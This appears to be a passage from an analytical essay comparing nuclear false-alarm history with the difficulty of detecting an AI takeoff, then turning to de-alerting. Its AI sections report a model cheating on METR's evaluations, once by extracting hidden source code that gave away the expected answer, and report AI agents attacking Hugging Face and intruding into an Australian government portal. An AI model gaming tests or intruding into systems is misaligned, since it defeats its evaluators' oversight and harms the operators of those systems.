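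Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to see whether the error would return, and it did at 3:38 p.m. Programmers had installed a software fix to catch a repeat, but it did not identify the error immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the officers went no further than a Missile Display Conference, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, adds that the emergency command plane did not move. The same equipment had failed on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Officers recognised the error immediately and alerted no forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

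Newspapers made the chip famous because it cost 46 cents. Investigators concluded that it was to blame, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. The design of the message was at least as much at fault. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers could not see the false warnings it was sending. NORAD later changed the message format and added a display.

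### Alarms that came from the sensors

In November 1979 and June 1980, warning computers indicated a missile attack, although the sensors had correctly detected none. A false alarm is harder to dismiss when a sensor has detected something.

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, five weeks before the simulated attack, the war room put Odom on a Threat Assessment Conference. Odom told Brzezinski later that day that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon (*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He also thought the rules required the duty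 officer to call a different conference, which would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its crews. The predicted impact area for one of them looked unusual, which led to another Threat Assessment Conference.

The best-known alarm of this kind occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when computers at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet bunker near Moscow, reported that a satellite had detected the launch of an American ICBM. They then reported four more launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits and looked like missile exhaust.

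Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the warning was false. He had learned to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense to him. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars detected nothing during the several minutes he waited, but they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so at first this was weak evidence that the warning was false.

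Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had declared the warning genuine, his superiors and the political leaders would still have had to believe it and order a launch, probably before the radars could have contradicted it. The popular version is that he prevented a nuclear war by himself by keeping the warning from his superiors, but accounts differ on whether he told them about it during the alarm. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, was the first to hear his report of the incident and at first praised him.

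Soviet leaders might have been readier to believe a warning then than at other times. The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents showing that senior people in the Politburo, the armed forces and the intelligence services feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that autumn. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the alarm. Blair thought this was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war, but his judgement depends on how frightened leaders would have responded to a report they may never have received. The evidence for the incident is also much weaker than for the American alarms, because it depends heavily on what Petrov and Votintsev remembered years later.

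On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the aurora. A Russian radar at Olenegorsk detected it. Its speed and path resembled those of a Trident missile fired from a submarine, and when its stages separated, it looked like a missile releasing several warheads. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped, because a lone missile made military sense. A nuclear explosion high above Russia could blind the radars before a larger attack.

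The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and the nuclear briefcase he could use to authorise a launch switched on for the first time in an emergency. Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. A Trident missile launched from the Barents Sea could have reached Russia in about ten minutes, and the radar crews took about eight to work out that the rocket was heading out to sea. It fell near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

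The scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, about the rocket, although it is sometimes described as unannounced. The Russian foreign ministry failed to tell the armed forces. The active briefcase meant only that Yeltsin could have ordered a launch, and there was no crisis that January to make an attack seem likely.

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 | 25 January 1995 |
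|---|---|---|---|---|
| What appeared | Mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles at one post; other numbers elsewhere | One ICBM, then four more | One rocket resembling a Trident |
| Source of the error | Test scenario in the live computers | Faulty circuit in the message equipment | Sunlight on clouds, seen by satellite | Real rocket, seen by radar |
| Evidence against an attack | Silent satellites and radars | Silent sensors; contradictory screens | Too few missiles; no radar confirmation | Flight path away from Russia |
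| Time to dismiss it | Under 6 minutes, or 8 | Minutes to doubt it, 32 to close the conference | Several minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Highest level reached during the alarm | Threat Assessment Conference | Threat Assessment Conference; perhaps Brzezinski | Petrov, or his superiors | President Yeltsin |

### Why a second sensor matters

Satellites detect a missile's heat, while radars track the missile itself, so glare that causes a false satellite warning will not affect the radar. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much this helps, using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

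Suppose a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one hour out of every 10,000. Before any alarm, the chance of an attack in a given hour is the prior. Then

chance that an alarm is true = (prior × 0.99) / (prior × 0.99 + (1 − prior) × 0.0001)

Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour of peacetime is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million hours, or more than a thousand years, we would expect one attack and about 1,000 false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore only about 0.1 percent, even with a very good sensor.

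In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack in any given hour might be 1 in 1,000. Over 10,000 such hours there would be ten attacks, nearly all of them detected, and one false alarm. The same alarm would then mean about a 91 percent chance of attack. In the earlier examples, that would meet the launch threshold for a president whose only missiles were in silos, but not for one with safe submarines.

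A crisis might also make false alarms more common, because both sides move forces and crews report things they would normally ignore. If the rate rose tenfold, to one hour in 1,000, the 91 percent would fall to about 50 percent.

A second sensor that works equally well and fails independently can confirm the first alarm or cast doubt on it. After one peacetime alarm, the chance of attack is about 1 in 1,000, the same as the prior in the crisis, so an alarm from the second sensor raises it to about 91 percent. If the first sensor gives an alarm during the crisis and the second detects nothing, the chance of attack drops from 91 percent to about 9 percent. Officers caught the American computer errors in roughly this way, though they had several sensors that showed no attack.

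The calculation fails if the sensors share faults. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, perhaps because both send their data through the same computer, about 100 false alarms would appear on both sensors over the 10 million peacetime hours, against one real attack. Two alarms together would then mean about a 1 percent chance of attack instead of 91 percent. On 3 June 1980, screens at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command both showed missiles, but NORAD's faulty equipment was feeding both, so the second screen added almost no evidence of an attack. Luckily, the errors were random and the screens disagreed. In November 1979, by contrast, the same simulated attack had gone to every post.

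Independent evidence also takes time to gather. Radar that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only once the missiles would have come into its view, and waiting for that could use up most of the president's seven minutes. The alarm is also most believable in a crisis, when the pressure not to wait is strongest.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country "close to unleashing nuclear war". The machines had produced false data, but trained people had recognised it and prevented anything irrevocable. The senators considered starting the bombers' engines prudent, since crews have very little time to escape a real attack and many more steps are required before a bombing mission. Brown had reached a similar conclusion about the November alarm, telling Carter that the warning system was "fundamentally sound". An opinion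 article at Warrior Maven cites the senators' findings to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and stresses that no Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it sounds. There were only four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980. If one in ten led to a Missile Attack Conference, there would still be about a two-thirds chance that none of the four did. The evidence also comes from a 1980 report, which cannot cover later decades.

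Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed the official view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises. He regarded the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that a complicated system will produce sooner or later, however careful its operators are. Officials had blamed a cheap chip or someone using the wrong tape, and he thought this let them avoid asking why such small faults could spread through the system. He also thought that if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

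A real launch could plausibly have coincided with the false warning. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet training launch caused a Threat Assessment Conference. Had the two happened together, the satellites would have detected real launches, and the best evidence against the false display would have been missing.

Much of the later evidence supports Sagan on the organisation. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but did not get one for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Within four months, test data entered the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar's computer processed a simulated missile as real on 5 March, and how an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction,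 set a switch wrongly on 6 March. Officers caught both errors immediately. They had warned everyone involved in the second test 72 hours ahead.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that the false events had not stopped. Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared management of missile warning, and that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules as a payroll office. The system it used in 1980 was based on a 1968 design.

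The documents also favour Sagan because they trace three false alarms to sensible precautions that created new ways for the system to fail. The November alarm came from a test of the warning computers, the one on 3 June from messages that checked the communication lines, and the one on 6 June from an attempt to find the fault.

In June 1980 Brown told Carter that the continuing alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still believed that human safeguards would prevent an attack based on false information, but he now also worried that officers who had seen too many false alarms would ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater shared this worry. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the June data as false, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a genuine attack that began during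 it.

The American safeguards also did not reassure the Soviets. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and complained that, according to press reports, nobody had informed Carter or Brown. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Washington could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing to fly might raise their own alert and start a chain reaction. The official who answered could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

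Defenders of the warning system have the stronger case that the United States did not come close to launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. The sensors showed no attack, officers noticed this within minutes, and nobody recommended a launch to the president. Sagan's concern is the next alarm, which might come during a crisis and might involve a sensor that had actually detected something. Neither the Threat Assessment Conferences of those years nor the 1995 alarm tested the system under both conditions. The 1983 alarm partly did, and the result depended on a Soviet duty officer's opinion of how the Americans would start a war.

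### Putting a number on the risk

The best-known estimate of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013). Inadvertent war here means a war that begins when a government mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assumed that false alarms arrive at random at some average rate, and they used a fault tree, a diagram of what has to go wrong for an accident to happen. They based the rates of alarms and crises on public information, including past near misses. In one version of the model, leaders might launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, and in another they might also do so in calmer times.

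Their central estimates were around 1 percent a year, with a range from well under a tenth of a percent to several percent. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how likely leaders are to launch when a serious false alarm reaches them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one such alarm occurs every five years. If leaders would launch on 0.1 percent of these alarms, the risk of war is 0.02 percent a year. If they would launch on 2 percent, the risk is 0.4 percent, and if they would launch on 10 percent, it is 2 percent. No leader has ever launched, so the right figure can't be determined from history.

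It is tempting to answer that the risk must be low, since about sixty years of missile warnings have passed without an accidental nuclear war. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is

chance of no accidental war in 60 years = (1 − annual risk)⁶⁰

| Annual risk | Chance of 60 years without an accidental war | Chance of an accidental war in the next 100 years |
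|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 94 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 55 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 99 percent |

The record of sixty quiet years is fairly strong evidence against a risk of 5 percent a year. It does little to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent, because sixty quiet years are more likely than not under either. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by less than two to one. Yet if the rates stayed constant, the total risk over the next century would be about 10 percent at the lower rate and 63 percent at the higher.

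The formula also gives the record too much weight by treating all sixty years alike. A calm year with submarines safely at sea is weak evidence about the risk in a crisis when both sides are ready to launch within minutes, and there have been few years with such a crisis. A full nuclear war might also have left nobody to study the record, so surviving historians would find a long run of years without an accidental war even if the risk had been high and they had been lucky.

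## What would warn of an AI takeoff, and how the warning could be wrong

An AI takeoff would have no signature comparable to the heat of a missile's exhaust. It would happen inside data centres that already run day and night and look much the same from outside whether their AI systems are answering customers' questions or designing their successors. A government would have to rely on indirect signs, most of which the rival could hide or distort.

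### What a government could watch

| Sign | What it can show | How late it arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | How well a model does on set tasks | Often only when the developer releases the model, which may be months after training | The developer, who decides which models outsiders can test |
| Task-length measurements | How long a task AI can finish by itself | After testers get access and run the tests | Independent testers, if the developer lets them in |
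| Computing power and electricity use | How much AI a country could train or run | Early, while data centres are still under construction | The owner, although large sites are hard to hide |
| Developers' reports of automated research | How much of the research AI does | Weeks to months | The developer |
| Espionage | Plans, internal results and unreleased models | Possibly within days | The spying government, unless the rival feeds it false material |
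| Sudden secrecy | That a developer has something to protect | At once, but the reason may never come out | The developer |

Data centres are the easiest of these to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the buildings are very large and give off a lot of heat. But observing a building shows only how much computing a country could do. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

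Analysts who count chips can also miss progress that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Satellite photographs don't show algorithms, model designs or training methods, but Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track them as closely as hardware.

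Spies might detect signs of an AI takeoff. Arnold thinks this is easier for Chinese agencies than for American ones, because security at American laboratories is lax, while China's leading firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. American analysts can, however, learn something from the models that some Chinese companies release openly. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to plant false evidence that it is behind. A break-in that lets a government monitor a project may also let it steal the results, so the victim cannot be sure whether the intruder meant to monitor or to steal.

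Some warning signs, such as revenue, are visible from outside the laboratories, but they can also mislead. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

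### Tests that ran out of range

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. A test with that limit cannot distinguish a model that can manage 20 hours from one that can manage 200, so it could not detect a takeoff that began above the limit.

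METR (2026) had a different problem in June, when its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40), while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400).

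According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of these numbers would make the model roughly equal to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. A rival government could have read the same test results as no advance at all or as an enormous jump.

METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, but a foreign government would have had to take that on trust.

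### Anthropic's research figures

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Anthropic used to rate AI's role in its research. The research group Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's research was at these two levels, and none had reached AL5.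 Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on Slack messages and other internal records.

The share of research work that AI leads does not measure how fast research is going, even though an increase from 1 to 26 percent in six months looks like the start of a takeoff. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. The share must also level off as it nears 100 percent, whether or not progress levels off.

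Figures for how much code a company writes are also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, doubts that more code translates directly into faster research. If half of a project's time goes to work other than coding, and AI cannot shorten that work, even instant coding would only double the project's pace.

Later in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document issued with the model), Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

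A frightened government could have read the 26 percent as the start of a takeoff, and the later finding might not have reassured it. A company close to a takeoff would have reason to play down its progress if it feared sabotage or regulation. Anthropic also had a reason to exaggerate, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What METR found inside the company

Better evidence came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent about eleven weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.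 METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people were still in charge of the research.

This can be reconciled with what Anthropic had reported in September. If AI accounted for just over half of the extra 0.9, it had made progress about 1.5 times as fast, well short of a doubling. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought on her own reading that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. So informed people could disagree about whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

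Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the change. Much of the evidence came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, so a government that monitored only the size of training runs would also have missed the acceleration.

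A spy might have estimated the pace of AI progress less accurately than the public. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues place spying on developers' workplace messages at the bottom of their escalation ladder. An agency that did this could have read genuine messages describing a twelvefold gain and concluded that a takeoff was well under way, when the measured pace of progress had not quite doubled.

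METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

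Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani describe two weaknesses in the November estimate in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look bigger.

Outsiders cannot fully check these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Those are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but a rival could not tell from the redactions whether Anthropic was protecting a modest improvement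 or a breakthrough.

The acceleration began around October 2025, and METR confirmed it thirteen months later. The invented timetable for an AI takeoff allowed five months for detection and confirmation together. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since analysts need several months of data to distinguish a new trend from a run of good results. Progress at nearly twice the old rate is not itself a takeoff, since both a takeoff and an acceleration that soon levelled off would pass through this stage.

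### Two slow attributions

Even the company that runs an AI system may be slow to find out what the system has done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. Explaining the attack took longer, and METR's *Featured Research* page dates its independent investigation of how the agents reasoned and worked together to 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

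The other case took even longer. An intrusion into an Australian government portal happened on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion.

The two incidents show only that people can be slow to attribute the actions of AI systems, and neither was a takeoff or evidence of one. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less evidence to work with than the developer. A twelve-week delay would take up about a quarter of a year-long takeoff. Part of the Australian delay came after OpenAI knew, because it took at least ten days to tell the government. A rival therefore could not conclude from a developer's silence that nothing had happened.

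### Whether rivals can see enough

MAIM can work only if a government can tell when a rival's bid for superintelligence is under way. Arnold considers this requirement the most serious problem with the idea. If a government wrongly thinks its rival is about to succeed, it may start a needless conflict, and if it misses a real bid, it may never get another chance to respond.

Arnold raises two difficulties besides misleading indicators and the dangers of spying. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts clearly understood it. There are also many laboratories to watch, including at least a dozen in the United States working on frontier models, and some of them spread their work over several sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development is less centralised, but Arnold objects that the tools do not exist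 yet and might arrive too late. Meanwhile, as in Schelling's burglar problem, each side could reason that the other will attack its data centres if a breakthrough seems near, and decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied a month later in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. In their view MAIM would help, because it encourages rivals to talk, allow inspections and escalate in small steps. They also think that fast progress would still leave time to react, since in most projections an intelligence explosion takes months or years to produce superintelligence.

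They are right that governments would be poorly informed under any policy, but some policies need good information more than others. Mazarr's alternative relies on resilience, such as stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure, which would be useful even if the warning was wrong. Sabotage after a false warning causes a conflict without preventing anything. The observability objection therefore damages the case for MAIM more than the case for resilience.

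### No agreed threshold

A government with excellent intelligence would still have to decide what counts as a takeoff. David Abecassis examined this problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI published the essay as his own view, not the institute's. He draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from the literature:

1. The rival cannot take the forbidden action without crossing a red line.
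2. The government making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble with most of these, but that its main flaw is the lack of a clear line that governments can monitor. Hendrycks's example of a red line was a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. The step from acceptable automated programming to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short. A developer could also approach the line through "salami slicing", advancing in increments too small to justify an attack.

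Moving the line back to an earlier stage does not solve the problem. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so training a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

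Abecassis also finds a circular argument in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help states obtain inspections, so they don't have to rely on spies alone. But if a government needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line, it cannot make a convincing threat until it has them. It could threaten something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have reason to resist.

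Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of red line matters. Suppose a rival had chosen one of four in advance and then read everything published by early November 2026.

| Possible red line | Evidence | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads a quarter of the research | 26 percent in August, by Anthropic's own rating | Yes, just |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | 1.9 times as fast, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | Unclear |
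| A model can do a task that takes a person 40 hours | METR's tests reached their limit at about 16 hours | Nobody could tell |
| AI does the research with no human involved | Anthropic found no area at this level | No |

The last line is closest to the one Hendrycks proposed. A rival that waited for it to be crossed would have had no warning while Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed. METR had pointed out this gap in May.

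Mazarr agrees that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, but he finds this reassuring. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, a government that missed any one step would lose little. He admits that leaders who expected a sudden shift might still behave dangerously. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues predicted that rivals would examine each other's AI programmes "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

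Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Rivals could also clarify their limits in regular talks or, if talks failed, through small acts of sabotage. IAPS adds that Russia does not know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down near NATO territory, but it is more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired.

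In these examples, however, both sides can recognise the act and are unsure only how much of it the other will tolerate. A pilot knows when he has entered foreign airspace, but engineers who let an AI system handle a few more experiments this month than last are doing ordinary work. Ambiguity may still make a developer more careful, but it doesn't help the rival government decide when to act, and that government's officials may each have a different threshold in mind.

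Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor these more easily, but would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if automated research proves too close to superintelligence, and think inspections would help enforce them. METR's findings suggest that such a limit would have to be strict, because Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. A limit that only held training compute to its existing growth might not have prevented the speedup.

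### Errors in minutes and errors in months

Analysts can tell that a missile warning was false within about half an hour, because no warheads arrive, but a false warning of an AI takeoff has no such deadline. If analysts report in March that a rival's takeoff has begun and nothing dramatic has happened by June, they may conclude that they were wrong, or that the rival is hiding its results. If they suspect hiding, even evidence of ordinary progress could look like part of the deception, and the false belief could last for months.

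Having months to check a warning helps most with questions of fact, such as whether an unreleased model exists or whose agents broke into a computer. Extra checks would not settle whether progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a takeoff, because that depends on the definition of takeoff.

More reports may also add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a takeoff has begun, and each month they receive a report that is 1.2 times as likely if one has begun as if it hasn't. If they treat twelve such reports as independent, their estimate rises to about 32 percent. If all twelve repeat the same evidence, it should rise only once, to about 6 percent. The automation index, the productivity polls and METR's estimate all drew on Anthropic's internal records or staff, so they are much less independent than a satellite and a radar.

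A missed warning is also a more realistic danger with AI than with missiles. Satellites would be unlikely to miss the launch of hundreds of ICBMs, but a government could easily overlook an AI takeoff in unreleased models on existing chips. It might also have the evidence and not believe it. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could have accurate reports from inside an American laboratory and still be caught by surprise.

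The government could guard against this by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then sabotage more projects that posed no threat. The history of missile warning at least gives some idea of how often false alarms occur. Nobody has yet observed an AI takeoff, so there are no past cases for estimating how often governments would miss one.

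## De-alerting: proposals to give leaders more time, and the case against

De-alerting would prevent a false missile warning from starting a war by making a launch take hours, days or weeks, long enough for people to discover the mistake. A country would keep its weapons and lose only the ability to launch them immediately.

Washington and Moscow have taken nuclear weapons off alert on a large scale once. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off the alert they had maintained for decades. He also stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines, all of them due for retirement under a treaty. The operation took a few days. A week later, Mikhail Gorbachev ordered his forces to deactivate more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. Most of the remaining missiles on both sides stayed ready to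 launch.

### Ways to slow a launch

The most thorough method is to take the warheads off the missiles and store them somewhere else. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, estimated that putting them back would take weeks. Satellites could detect the work, and inspectors could check that the warheads had been removed. Russian experts objected that their country had nowhere to store so many warheads.

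Other methods leave the warhead in place and disable something the missile needs to fly. Maintenance crews can pin open the switch that lets the engine ignite, as American crews did with the Minuteman IIs in 1991. Someone then has to enter each silo to undo it. Crews can also remove the battery that runs the guidance system, or replace the nose cone with a flat cover that shelters the warheads but could not survive a flight. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, a June 1997 article, suggested putting heavy objects on the silo lids and removing the explosive charges that blow the lids open.

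Delays to submarine launches are harder for other countries to verify. About half of the American missile submarines at sea in 1997 were already on lower alert because they were still travelling to their launch stations, and their crews needed about 18 hours of work before they could fire. Blair and his co-authors thought most submarines could stay at that lower alert. American crews could also remove the guidance units from their missiles and store them on board, but Russian crews can't reach their missiles from inside the submarine. A navy could instead keep its submarines out of range of their targets, which would delay a launch by the time needed to sail back.

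The simplest change is to drop launch on warning from the war plans and leave the missiles as they are. Crews could still launch within minutes, but the president would no longer have to decide before the warheads landed. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, argues that such a policy needs no verification, because a country that refuses to fire on a false alarm is safer whether or not its enemy believes the promise. But a frightened president could abandon the policy during an alarm.

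| Change | Time needed to reverse it | Could another country check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and store the warheads | Weeks | Yes, by satellite and inspection |
| Pin open the ignition switches | As long as crews take to visit every silo | Only by inspecting the silos |
| Weigh down or immobilise the silo lids | As long as it takes to bring in cranes | Weights are visible from above; missing parts need inspection |
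| Disable truck-mounted launchers | At least a few hours | Mainly by inspection |
| Keep submarines on lower alert | 18 to 24 hours | Not while they are at sea |
| Keep submarines out of range | About a day for every 900 km, at 20 knots | Not without giving away their positions |
| Drop launch on warning from war plans | None | No |

Some gestures add no useful time. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could reload the targets within seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident without a target would have automatically reverted to its wartime target.

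### From the 1997 plan to the Obama review

Blair and colleagues were mainly worried about Russia. Its navy usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and most of its truck-mounted missiles sat in garages. The General Staff apparently feared that only tens of missiles would survive an American attack unless Russia launched at once. Russia would also have had to decide using a failing warning system, since only a third of its modern radars worked.

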